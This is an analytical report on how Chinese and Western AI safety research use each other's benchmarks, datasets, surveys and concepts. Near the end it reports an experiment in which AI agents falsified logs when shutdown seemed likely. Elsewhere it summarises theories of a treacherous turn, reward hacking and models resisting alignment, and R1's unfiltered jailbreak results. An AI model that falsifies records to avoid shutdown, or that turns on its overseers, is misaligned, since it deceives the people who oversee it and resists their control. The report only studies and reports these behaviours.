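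Western developers' limited use of Chinese datasets partly reflected their slowness to adopt newer tests, including Western ones. All of the top five datasets dated from 2020 or 2022, whereas more than two-thirds of the 144 datasets in the review came out in 2023 or 2024. Chinese institutions had also produced few open datasets. Tsinghua University and Alibaba had each contributed to four of the 144, compared with 15 each for Stanford University and the Allen Institute for AI.

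The review also misses some important uses of Chinese datasets because it counts only published test results. A dataset used in training can affect how a Western model behaves without appearing in those results. Microsoft trained Phi-3 on BeaverTails, for example, but reported the model's safety results only on private datasets, so Phi-3 adds nothing to the count for any open dataset. It is one of three such releases in the review, and 11 of the 16 releases with safety results used private data.

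Recent documents from the leading American developers suggest that private and specialised tests still matter a great deal. OpenAI bases some of its main safety results for GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real users and attacks by human testers, so an outside dataset from any country would play no part in those results. In the system card reporting its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic highlights four cybersecurity tests: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. These measure a model's cybersecurity abilities, whereas BeaverTails concerns whether an answer is harmful.

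A question set like BeaverTails is therefore a poor fit for some of the most prominent tests of the newest models. It is better suited to guard models, which label questions and answers. That may be why it is much more visible in papers about guard models than in chatbot developers' own safety results.

### Chinese models in Western safety research

Western safety researchers also use Chinese AI models, which is different from using Chinese safety research. Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models, so anyone can download them, retrain them and examine their inner workings. If a team in London tested a new jailbreak on Qwen3 and Meta's Llama, it would cite Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, and a Chinese paper would gain a citation from Western safety research. But the team would have used Qwen3 because it needed a capable model it could download, and would have learned nothing from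 Chinese work on safety.

The same thing happens in the other direction. The Peking group cites Meta's papers because it used Meta's models to write the answers in its datasets. Those citations show that open models are useful, but they don't show whether the group learned from Meta's safety research.

NVIDIA, the American chip company, is a less clear example. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a guard model that NVIDIA built by training a small Google model on step-by-step reasoning about NVIDIA's own safety data. Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, generated that reasoning, so it was used to train a Western safety tool and not just as a test subject. However, NVIDIA drew on the Chinese model's general reasoning ability, not on a Chinese safety dataset or method.

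Classification errors can distort counts of Western citations to Chinese work. Technical reports on popular models can attract a great many citations, so if ETO's imperfect classifier misclassified one as a safety paper, the error could noticeably raise the average citation count for Chinese safety papers.

### Chinese work in the International AI Safety Report

Governments and their advisers can also use Chinese research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises for policymakers the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI. The first entries in its reference list are mostly documents about AI models, including American models and many Chinese ones, such as Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large. These references show close attention to Chinese AI development, but they describe models, so they are not evidence that the report relied on Chinese safety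 research.

Chinese experts also contributed directly to the report. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were among its senior advisers, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group, and China was represented on the expert panel that commented on drafts. Advisers can correct a claim about China or point the writers to research they would otherwise miss, but this help may not add a reference to a Chinese paper.

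The influence of a finding is generally harder to trace than the use of a dataset. A company that trains on BeaverTails has a reason to name it when describing its training data. Researchers at Fudan University have studied whether AI systems can copy themselves, and Shanghai AI Lab has evaluated models for severe risks. A Western laboratory that took such results seriously might design its own test, with its own models and data. It might cite the Chinese study as the reason for the test, list it as related work or leave it out. Only the first would be clear evidence that the Chinese finding had changed what the laboratory did.

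## Chinese use of Western safety research

Chinese developers test their models on Western safety benchmarks, and Chinese researchers rely heavily on Western accounts of how advanced AI could go wrong. The evidence is mostly individual cases. The clearest case of testing involves R1, a reasoning model that the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

### The safety tests in DeepSeek's R1 report

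*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the safety tests in a supplement. The longer version that DeepSeek posted online, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes results on six public safety tests, none of which came from an institution in China.

| Test | What it checks | Main makers | R1's score |
|---|---|---|---|
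| SimpleSafetyTests | Requests about scams, suicide, child abuse and similar harms | Patronus AI, University of Oxford | 97.5% |
| BBQ | Social bias | New York University | 96.6% |
| Anthropic Red Team | Human attempts to provoke harmful answers | Anthropic | 96.2% |
| XSTest | Unsafe answers and needless refusals | Bocconi University, University of Oxford | 95.3% |
| Do-Not-Answer | Requests a model should refuse, in 12 categories of harm | Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI (Abu Dhabi), University of Melbourne | 94.8% |
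| HarmBench | Harmful requests, including breaches of copyright | Center for AI Safety, University of Illinois | 89.3% |

DeepSeek copied the scores for the first four tests from HELM, a public evaluation site at Stanford University, and ran the other two itself. HarmBench normally uses a fairly small Llama 2 model to judge the answers, but DeepSeek found its verdicts unreliable and used OpenAI's GPT-4o instead.

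R1's HarmBench score was 89.3% with DeepSeek's content filter and 35% without it. DeepSeek attributes the low score to copyright questions. For example, R1 did not refuse a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which counted as unsafe. Copyright may not be the whole explanation, because R1 without the filter also gave unsafe answers to 86% of the jailbreak prompts in DeepSeek's own tests. But the lyrics example shows that a company using a foreign test is judged by the test makers' idea of harm, just as a Western company that trains on BeaverTails adopts its annotators' standards.

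DeepSeek's filter follows different standards. It searches users' questions for sensitive keywords and sends any matching conversation to another DeepSeek model, which checks it against 11 written rules. Some of these rules, such as the one against helping people make weapons or commit fraud, would suit any country. Others require answers to comply with local law and forbid teaching people how to bypass network restrictions.

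DeepSeek also wrote its own test, because public datasets differ too much in language, size and method for comparisons between types of harm. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 types of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o also judged the answers to these questions, and its judgments matched those of humans in over 95% of a sample. DeepSeek later extended the test to 50 languages.

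*The State of AI Safety in China*, by Concordia AI, describes three Chinese public tests that were also available by May 2024: SALAD-Bench and FLAMES from Shanghai AI Lab, and OpenEval from Tianjin University. FLAMES checks for harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. DeepSeek included none of the three in its six public tests. Its choices were conventional, though, since they included BBQ and Anthropic's red-team data, two of the five most used datasets in Röttger's review of 2024 model releases.

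R1 is one model from one company, and its tests date from 2025. The report on DeepSeek's newer model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares it with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on Chinese writing, but this measures quality and not safety. Nobody seems to have done a review like Röttger's for Chinese developers alone, so it is unclear how typical R1 is.

### Peking University's survey of alignment

Western ideas also shape how Chinese researchers define the field. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, review research on making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Their survey cites hundreds of works, as surveys do, so the number of Western references means little. It is more informative to ask which works the survey's argument depends on:

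- Their definition of alignment follows a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues, then at DeepMind.
- Their main argument for taking the largest risks seriously comes from Richard Ngo's 2020 essay on AI safety. Ngo argues that people may well build superintelligent systems, that these may pursue large-scale goals which conflict with human values, and that humans could then lose control of the future.
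- They divide most failures into two kinds from Western papers. In reward hacking, a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns the wrong goal in training and competently pursues that goal elsewhere.
- They use Dan Hendrycks's work to separate alignment from the rest of AI safety. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco.

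The survey relies on these works for its definition, its motivation and its account of what goes wrong, which is much more than citing them in passing.

Many Western researchers divide alignment into an outer problem, giving a system the right goal, and an inner problem, making sure it adopts that goal. The survey by Ji and colleagues replaces this division with a cycle of four parts. Learning from feedback roughly matches the outer problem, and learning under distribution shift (keeping a system aligned in situations unlike its training) roughly matches the inner one. The other two parts are assurance, which means checking the trained system, and governance. People then use what they learn from the checks to revise the requirements for the next round of training.

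The survey also proposes four aims for an aligned system: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Ji and colleagues present these as an expansion of narrower standards, including the Western rule that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. Another survey, *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), has since cited and described the Peking survey's four-part classification.

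Sixteen of the survey's 24 authors were at Peking University, and four were at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon or the University of Southern California. Full counting would credit the survey to Britain and the United States as well as China.

### How Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen used Bostrom

Western safety ideas had reached senior Chinese scientists before the boom in chatbots. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), published in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal, discusses the dangers of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Its last two authors, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen of Peking University, both sat on a committee that advises the government on AI. The academy funded the work through a project on making Chinese AI secure and self-reliant.

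They draw most heavily on *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. From Bostrom they take the "treacherous turn", the point at which an AI that obeyed people while it was weak becomes strong enough to stop. They also take four ways to give an AI safe motives:

- Direct specification means writing down rules or goals.
- Domesticity means limiting the AI's ambitions.
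- Augmentation means starting with an agent whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent.
- Indirect normativity means giving the AI a procedure for working out what is right.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper on practical failures such as harmful side effects, appears once, as an example of foreign interest in the subject. They attribute it to OpenAI, although half of its authors worked at Google. A citation count would not show how differently they use the book and the paper, because it would give each one citation.

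*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* takes its account of an AI's motives largely from one foreign book, although 14 of its 23 references (61%) are to Chinese works. Many of the Chinese references support other parts of the argument, such as a discussion of brain-like computers.

The borrowing was deliberate. Liu and colleagues wrote that China was behind the international frontier in this area and that its researchers and companies paid it too little attention. They recommended following the international discussion closely.

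### Four Western essays in the Chinese media

Western safety writing also reaches a much larger public in China. For AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, analysed 61 articles and posts from mainland China about four essays:

- "Situational Awareness", by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had 13 Chinese articles.
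- "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, had six.
- "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, had more than 20.
- "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, also had more than 20.

The study estimates that coverage of the last two probably reached over a million readers, and that coverage of the others reached hundreds of thousands. Popular technology accounts on the messaging app WeChat wrote the best summaries, while state-affiliated outlets showed little interest. About 85% of the sources took no position on the essay they described.

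Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" but 18% for Amodei's essay, which describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A financial news site translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the party. Self-censorship by writers and editors is a more likely explanation than state orders, according to the study, because the original essays are freely available in China. Readers may also care more about new technology than about geopolitics.

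AI Frontiers concludes that Western authors have more impact on Chinese discussions of AI safety than they may think. The coverage shows that people in China can easily learn about these arguments. But a neutral summary isn't evidence that anyone agreed with an essay or used it, and a view count includes people who read only a small part. Sheehan's research on regulation describes Chinese academics and journalists bringing foreign ideas into policymaking. This is a plausible route to influence, but the media study does not trace any particular idea along it.

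Media attention is a poor guide to scholarly citation, because journalists and researchers choose material for different reasons. "Situational Awareness" had a second wave of Chinese coverage about a year after publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had made large returns, which gave alignment researchers no new reason to cite it. Researchers mostly cite work that they build on, compare with their own or need to explain. A widely read essay can therefore have few citations, while a test that few people outside the field have heard of, such as XSTest, can be part of a major model's safety report.

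### Citations between AI patents

Patents offer a limited parallel on a much larger scale. For *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to identify AI patents and found about 650,000 that China granted between 2010 and 2023. These patents cite American AI patents far more intensively than other Chinese patents do, especially in language processing, machine learning and speech.

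Fang and colleagues also measure how much Chinese inventors cite American patents relative to Chinese ones:

relative citation propensity = (citations to US patents ÷ number of US patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents)

Suppose Chinese AI patents make 200 citations to a stock of 4 million American patents and 500 to a stock of 2 million Chinese ones. That is 50 citations per million American patents and 250 per million Chinese patents, so the propensity is 50/250, or 0.2. A value of 1 would mean inventors cite both countries' patents at the same rate. The calculation for American inventors reverses the countries.

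The propensity of each country's patents to cite the other's has risen since about 2005, so Chinese and American inventors are not cutting themselves off from each other. Chinese AI patents have a higher propensity to cite American patents than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents have a lower propensity to cite Chinese patents than other American patents do. Fang and colleagues show these trends only in charts, so the exact gaps are unclear.

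The measure adjusts for how many patents each country has, but not for how useful they are. China granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023, compared with 48,197 in the United States. If many Chinese patents are of little use, inventors in both countries will seem to favour American work. This affects AI and non-AI patents alike, so the differences between the two are more reliable than the overall level.

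Even so, the study provides little information about safety. Its categories of AI do not include safety, and many of the most important contributions to safety research, such as tests, datasets and concepts, are rarely patented. Patent examiners also add citations, so an inventor may not have read a patent that the application cites.

### The two directions compared

The table sets examples from both directions side by side.

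| Kind of work | Western work used in China | Chinese work used in the West |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | DeepSeek reports R1's results on mostly Western tests | IBM and ServiceNow test guard models on Peking University's data |
| Datasets | BeaverTails takes some of its questions from Anthropic | Microsoft and Roblox train models on BeaverTails |
| Methods | Safe RLHF adapts RLHF, and researchers in Beijing work on Constitutional AI | Later papers, some perhaps Western, extend the theory of Safe RLHF |
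| Concepts | Peking University's survey and the Huang and Gao article build on Western theories | Few clear examples, though another survey describes the Peking classification |

The imbalance is best documented for tests. Röttger's review found that Western datasets dominated the results that leading developers reported. This is stronger evidence than the single case of R1, but the review dates from 2024 and covers few of the tests that developers now use for AI agents.

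Neither China nor the West clearly relies more on the other's safety training data. Western companies have trained on BeaverTails, a Chinese dataset that draws heavily on Anthropic's data. But these are only a few cases, and nobody has counted how many Chinese companies train on Western safety data.

Evidence on methods is also limited. Safe RLHF is a variation on RLHF, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed. Concordia AI also describes a group of researchers who tried to improve on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles. They combined users' requests with a library of safety guidelines. Some of them worked at Microsoft Research Asia, so even this example is not purely a case of a Chinese institution using an American method.

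The exchange of concepts seems the most one-sided, although the evidence is again only examples. Concordia sorts even its catalogue of Chinese safety papers into categories inspired by Hendrycks's work. Some borrowed concepts are also becoming hard to trace, because researchers can test a familiar idea without citing the people who proposed it. Concordia's newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes an experiment by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, in which AI agents falsified logs when shutdown seemed likely. The idea that an AI might protect itself to achieve some other goal is much older, and Ji and colleagues trace it to Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom.

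### Timing, recognition and dependence

Much of the imbalance in concepts probably arose because the Western work came first. Bostrom's book came out in 2014 and "Concrete Problems" in 2016, years before Chinese groups published many papers on frontier safety. A Chinese survey written in 2023 had to discuss both works, as a British one would have. American researchers also cite them, so Chinese citations don't show unusual deference.

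The need for results that foreign readers recognise explains DeepSeek's choice of tests better than timing does. HarmBench dates from 2024, and SALAD-Bench was available by May of that year, so DeepSeek could have reported results on both. DeepSeek wanted to compare R1 with Claude, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, and HELM already had scores for four of the tests it used. Outsiders can check those scores, but not the results of DeepSeek's private test. Western companies have the same incentive when they test guard models on BeaverTails because earlier developers did.

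Dependence would mean that Chinese researchers could not do the work without Western tools. The closest example is DeepSeek's use of GPT-4o as a judge for HarmBench and for its own test. Access to American models is not guaranteed, and DeepSeek reported difficulty using o1 from mainland China. Still, DeepSeek already uses one of its own models to review risky conversations in its content filter, so it could probably replace GPT-4o with some loss of accuracy or credibility.

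Research on AI agent safety will help separate these explanations, because Chinese and Western groups took it up at about the same time. In 2026, Shanghai AI Lab released ATBench, a test built from 500 human-checked recordings of agent interactions, along with guard models based on Qwen and Meta's Llama. If the imbalance in tests came mainly from the West's early start, Western developers should use ATBench about as readily as Chinese developers use comparable Western tests. If they mostly ignore it, the early start will be a much weaker explanation.

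## Whether quality, language or research networks explain the gap

American chemists cite papers by leading Chinese chemists about 28% less often than comparable papers from other foreign countries. This result comes from the most careful test so far of why American researchers cite Chinese work so little. The test suggests that quality and topic explain only part of the gap, and that weak ties between researchers are the most likely reason for much of the rest. Nobody seems to have run the same test on AI safety papers, where the evidence for every explanation is weaker.

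The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Quality | American researchers cite Chinese papers as often as equally good papers from other foreign countries |
| Language | Papers from countries that speak English have an advantage over equally good papers from Germany or Japan |
| Prejudice against Chinese names | Researchers with Chinese names get fewer citations wherever they work |
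| Topic | The gap disappears among papers on the same narrow subject |
| Networks | Chinese researchers who trained in the United States get more American citations than those who did not |

### Chinese and foreign chemistry papers of similar quality

Qiu and colleagues studied chemistry articles published between 2000 and 2018. American papers cited the average Chinese article 0.94 times, compared with 1.92 times for the average article from other countries outside the United States. The researchers estimated the gap at 48% using a statistical model. It fell to 34% when they compared articles from the same year, since Chinese articles were newer on average, and to 24% when they compared articles from the same year and journal.

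A journal is only a rough guide to quality, because good journals publish some forgettable papers. Qiu and colleagues therefore matched individual articles. They took the 1% of chemists who had published most in 31 leading journals and left out those based in the United States. Of the 751 chemists for whom they had enough information, 156 were in China. For each Chinese article, they looked for articles from other countries that had:

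- the same journal and year of publication
- a similar number of authors
- a lead researcher who finished a PhD at about the same time
- a similar number of citations from outside the United States, after a discount for home bias.

Researchers found matches for 6,905 Chinese articles. Suppose a chemist in Nanjing and one in Amsterdam each publish an article in the same journal in 2012, and both articles receive about 20 citations from outside the United States. If quality fully explained the gap, American chemists should cite the two articles equally often.

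To test this, they used a topic-matching program to find about 12 later American papers on the same subject as each article. On average, 3.2% of these papers cited the article. The rate for Chinese articles was about 0.9 percentage points lower, which is the 28% gap. This is slightly more than the 24% above, but matching may not have widened the gap, because the two figures come from different samples and measure different things.

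Qiu and colleagues found a similar gap whether they counted home citations in full, ignored them, or dropped citations from the matching altogether. The gap also showed no clear trend over the period, so it was not just a passing effect of China's late arrival. No other country with enough articles to test had a clear disadvantage, and Swiss and German articles did considerably better than their matches.

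Companies seem to overlook Chinese chemistry research too. American patents cited the average Chinese article 0.083 times and the average article from other foreign countries 0.255 times. After matching, the gap was between 30% and 42% in most versions of the test. Academic politics alone can't easily explain this result, because an inventor who wants a process to work has little reason to ignore a useful article because of where it came from.

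Matching can't remove every difference in quality, because two articles with the same number of citations might still differ in ways that matter to American chemists. However, if researchers in Europe and Japan also overlook Chinese work, the method pairs each Chinese article with a slightly weaker foreign one, and the true gap is larger than 28%. The analysis is also limited because only 14% of the American papers that cited the matched articles passed the program's test for being on the same topic, though Qiu and colleagues got much the same result when they included the others.

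### How much of the safety gap this could explain

If American safety researchers discount Chinese papers by 28%, as American chemists do, this would explain only a modest part of the gap in average citations. Suppose American papers supply a fifth of the citations to Chinese safety papers, or about 7 of the average 35.5. Without the discount, those 7 would be nearly 10, and the Chinese average would be about 38. The American average is 48.1, so this would close a little over a fifth of the gap. The effect would be larger if Europeans also discount Chinese papers.

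The discount would not explain most of the imbalance at NeurIPS either. Without it, the Chinese share of references in American papers would rise from 9% to about 12%, still far below the 41% that went to American work. The chemistry study compares Chinese papers with other foreign papers, so it does not measure Americans' preference for American papers, which probably accounts for more of the imbalance.

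### How other researchers judge Chinese safety papers

Citations are an awkward measure of quality here because they are also what needs explaining. Prizes provide a separate judgement. In July 2025 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language processing, gave a Best Paper award to *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the Peking University group behind BeaverTails. The paper argues that models trained to behave safely tend to slip back towards what they learned before that training.

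One prize is weak evidence about the average Chinese paper, but it shows that a Chinese group can produce safety research that an international conference ranks among its best. ETO's figures support this, since Chinese safety papers are almost as likely as American ones to be top-cited. Any quality problem is more likely to affect the many ordinary papers, or the few that become standard references, than all of Chinese safety research.

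A more basic problem is that few researchers seem to check alignment results from any country. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a small pilot study of ten alignment papers, including work on human feedback, red-teaming and interpretability. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Nine had a substantial discussion of their own limitations.

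The pilot sampled only ten papers, and Navaie coded them alone. With a 95% confidence interval, the true share of alignment papers with independent verification could be as high as 27.8%. The pilot also doesn't compare countries, so it can't show whether Chinese results are more or less reliable than American ones. A better test would be to rerun the main experiments from matched Chinese and American safety papers and count how many results replicate.

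When results go unchecked, researchers also rely more on reputation. A researcher in London will probably trust an unverified result from a familiar Californian lab more than one from an unfamiliar group in Wuhan. The Wuhan group could therefore lose citations even if its work were sound.

### Was there a Chinese safety field to cite?

One sceptical account from 2023 held that China barely had an AI safety field. It described a single Chinese group doing technical alignment research, whose founder personally paid for everything, and discussion groups full of expatriates repeating Western ideas, mostly in English. It also said that Chinese scientists knew what to write to get papers past Western reviewers, so mentioning AI risk did not prove that they took it seriously. It argued that China needed to pay people to do technical work, because speeches and community-building had achieved very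 little.

Other people who knew China objected that these were unsourced personal impressions, and that such a large country had many different views. One of them had given a Chinese magazine an interview about AI safety that drew more than 100,000 views and only positive comments. This response is decent evidence of public interest, but it doesn't address the complaint about the shortage of technical research.

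The claim that only one group existed was soon out of date, if it was ever right. By the middle of 2023, Concordia AI was finding several Chinese frontier safety papers a month, and it has found many more since. By August 2024, Sheehan was describing a growing body of work on the alignment and robustness of advanced models. The complaint about money may have stayed accurate for longer, since EconoTimes still described independent funding for Chinese safety research as unclear in 2026.

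China's late start in AI safety research still affects citations, because researchers keep citing the papers that introduced the field's main problems, and most of those are Western. Some foreign readers may also have formed a low opinion of Chinese safety work in 2023 and never revisited it, though nobody has measured this.

### Papers written in Chinese and papers written in English

Few Western researchers can read Chinese, so a paper published only in Chinese will get few Western citations, however good it is. Most such papers are missing from ETO's database, so they can't lower the Chinese average. But the database may include those with an English title or abstract, even if most foreign researchers can't read the rest. It is unclear how many of these there are.

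The chemistry evidence gives little support to the claim, sometimes made, that Chinese papers in English are harder to use because they are poorly written. All the journals were in English, and chemists in countries where English is an official language had no advantage in American citations. Chemists in Germany and Switzerland did better than their matches, and those in Japan, whose language is at least as different from English as Chinese is, had no clear disadvantage.

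This test compares countries, so it can't detect whether a particular article is clumsy or confusing. It also covers elite chemists, who have usually written dozens of papers in English and can afford editing help. A new safety group at a provincial university might have more trouble writing in English. Researchers can now polish drafts with language models, so bad English should matter less for papers written today than for those in the chemistry study.

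### One word for safety and security

The double meaning of *anquan* can also keep interested readers from finding a paper. The word is very common in Chinese writing about AI policy. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* maps which terms occur together in policy texts. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* has direct links to more terms than any other word, including "artificial intelligence". The word with the most links in the American texts is "risk".

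The meaning of *anquan* changes with the context. Sheehan notes that some of China's first AI regulations required "safety/security evaluations" of algorithms, chiefly to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed people's rights. In July 2024, the Communist Party's leadership called for an oversight system for AI *anquan* in a passage that also covered food safety, drug safety and biosecurity. Sheehan takes the word there to mean large-scale threats to the public rather than what chatbots say.

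Suppose a team in Shanghai tests whether chatbots will help someone make a weapon, and translates its paper's title as "A Security Assessment of Large Models". A researcher in London who searches for "AI safety evaluation" might never see it. The researcher might also open a Chinese paper with "safety" in the title, find that it is about filtering political content, and stop looking at similar papers.

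Both mistakes are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how often either happens. Researchers could find out by collecting the English abstracts of Chinese papers that mention AI and security, and asking specialists which papers are really about safety. If most of the overlooked papers were about hacking or data protection, translation would be a minor problem.

### Chinese names and Chinese addresses

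If American chemists were prejudiced against Chinese names, chemists with Chinese names who worked outside mainland China should also lose citations. Qiu and colleagues identified 40 leading chemists with Chinese names who worked outside both mainland China and the United States, mostly in Taiwan, Hong Kong or Singapore. American papers cited their work at least as often as that of other foreign chemists, so the discount seems to be tied to working in mainland China.

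American researchers might still distrust Chinese institutions, possibly because several scandals over faked research have involved Chinese teams. Qiu and colleagues tested this by looking at subfields in which journals had retracted or corrected papers. The discount was slightly larger there, but the difference could be due to chance. They couldn't rule out a general hostility to Chinese institutions, because their sample had no foreign chemists at those institutions.

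The chemistry result may not hold in other fields. In *Unveiling citation bias in economics*, Yang and Zhou (2025) attribute a citation bias against Chinese-authored papers to taste-based discrimination, meaning dislike of a group rather than a belief that its work is worse. No one seems to have tested for such a bias in AI safety yet, though it would be fairly easy to do with researchers who have Chinese names and work in Singapore, Canada or Europe.

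### Differences in topic

American researchers would cite few Chinese safety papers if the two countries studied different topics. In chemistry, Americans do cite foreign articles more in subfields that are strong in the United States, but adjusting for this barely changed the citation gap for Chinese articles.

Rungta and colleagues found a similar pattern in natural language processing, where citation differences between countries persisted after they accounted for each paper's subfield and where it was published. But their data predate the chatbot boom, which changed what most people in the field work on.

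Topic could matter more in AI safety because some subjects are concentrated in Western labs. Few Chinese teams study interpretability, for example. Chinese groups have done much more on training data and on recognising harmful answers, the subjects where Western companies use BeaverTails.

Chinese labs also began testing later for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a biological attack. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a comparison of more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents, which found that American labs set out tests for these capabilities, while Chinese labs acknowledged the practice but had not adopted it systematically. Shanghai AI Lab is an exception, as its evaluations of severe risks have become more like American and British ones and use some of the same methods. Western researchers therefore have more reason to cite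 these evaluations than they had a few years earlier.

Some of this research may never be available to cite. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear risks can involve information that governments want to protect. A lab in either country might run such a test and publish only a summary. Bucknall and colleagues see research on verification (ways to check what an AI developer has done) and on shared protocols as more suitable for cooperation between rivals.

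Western researchers may overlook Chinese papers on the topics they study, or they may study different topics. Determining which requires a table of citations between Chinese and Western safety papers on each topic.

### Co-authors and foreign training

Researchers depend on other people to find relevant papers. A former supervisor may recommend one, or a co-author may suggest one they have cited before. Researchers with few American contacts have fewer people to mention their work in the United States.

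In the chemistry study, training in the United States roughly halved the discount for Chinese researchers. Former co-authors were more likely than strangers working on the same topic to cite an article. But having an American co-author on the article made no reliable difference, which suggests that long acquaintance matters more than co-authorship of a single paper.

American papers with at least one author who had a Chinese surname showed no clear discount in citing Chinese work, perhaps because these authors know more people in China or can read Chinese-language discussion of new work. This result is uncertain, because the estimate for these papers still amounts to a discount of about 14% on the average citation rate, with a wide margin of error. Qiu and colleagues conclude that limited awareness of Chinese work fits their evidence best. That seems right, though they reached this conclusion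 partly by ruling out other explanations.

The earlier finding by Wu and colleagues that researchers who move countries hardly change what they cite does not show that training abroad is unimportant, because the chemistry result is about who cites those researchers. Someone who returns to Beijing after five years in Boston may cite the same papers as before and still have 50 former colleagues in the United States who recognise their name.

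According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American safety papers and remained so through 2022, the last year with complete data. But a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign co-author, so most American safety researchers don't encounter Chinese work through a joint project.

Well-connected labs in China can reach readers abroad. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a way to train much deeper neural networks, and researchers around the world adopted the method. It was so useful that it might have spread from any lab, but the team also belonged to an American company with close links to the rest of the field, an advantage that most Chinese university groups lack.

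Politics could weaken these links. American academics who work with foreign partners may have to check sanctions lists and export controls. In 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, which led to investigations of several hundred researchers who had worked with Chinese scientists. The chemistry study only covers articles up to that year, so it can't show whether the investigations increased the discount.

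### Meetings between senior scientists

Senior Chinese and Western scientists have met much more often to discuss AI safety since 2023. Sheehan describes a forum in Beijing in June 2023 and, later that year, the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which produce joint statements. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who had spent 30 years at American universities, signed the first statement. In October 2023 he also co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

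These meetings may do little for citations. Most participants are already famous, and they discuss policy more than experiments. A doctoral student in Hangzhou with a new method for detecting jailbreaks benefits only if someone at the meeting passes the paper on. Visits, internships and joint projects between younger researchers would probably do more, but nobody has compared the effects.

### How research communities ignore each other

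Researchers can overlook each other's work even within the same country. AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination and unfair decisions, share some interests with safety researchers, yet the two groups rarely work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two groups.

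In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found a similar separation in what AI safety and AI ethics papers discuss. They used a language model to classify more than 3,500 papers from the two fields. About 60% of the safety papers never referred to AI ethics, and 75% of the ethics papers never referred to AI safety. Papers that mentioned the other field usually did so only in passing.

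The two studies show that a divide this wide can develop without a language or nationality barrier, but neither compares countries, so they don't show that Chinese and American safety researchers are equally separate. When *Mind the Gap!* removed the 400 best-connected authors from its network, the share of collaborations within one field rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. If links between Chinese and Western safety researchers also depend on a few people, losing a handful of them could weaken those links considerably.

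### Which organisations count as part of the field

Lists of organisations also affect which research gets noticed. Many important safety papers never appear at a conference, so researchers studying the field often start with the labs they know. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added papers from 35 labs, other organisations and individual researchers to an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work. Only one entry on their list is Chinese, and it covers two groups at Tsinghua University. The list omits Peking University and Shanghai AI Lab.

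They chose the entries by consulting earlier surveys of the field. This is sensible, but it is likely to miss any group that those surveys missed. Chinese papers could still enter through the peer-reviewed collection, so one entry in 35 does not mean that only 3% of the papers are Chinese.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five Western companies and six American universities. It examines how corporate and academic research differ and doesn't claim to cover the world. But a reader who treated these papers as representative of all safety research would conclude that Chinese organisations had contributed only as co-authors.

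Their results also point to a gap between companies and universities that has little to do with nationality. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Universities do most of the safety research in China, and Sheehan observed in 2024 that the leading Chinese AI companies published relatively little. Comparing Chinese papers with American ones therefore partly means comparing universities with companies that have famous models, large computing budgets and a worldwide audience. American universities such as Stanford and Berkeley are also at a disadvantage against these companies.

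Citation databases are also incomplete. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex and had to collect them from the company's website. A count that relied on OpenAlex alone would miss any references to Chinese work in those papers.

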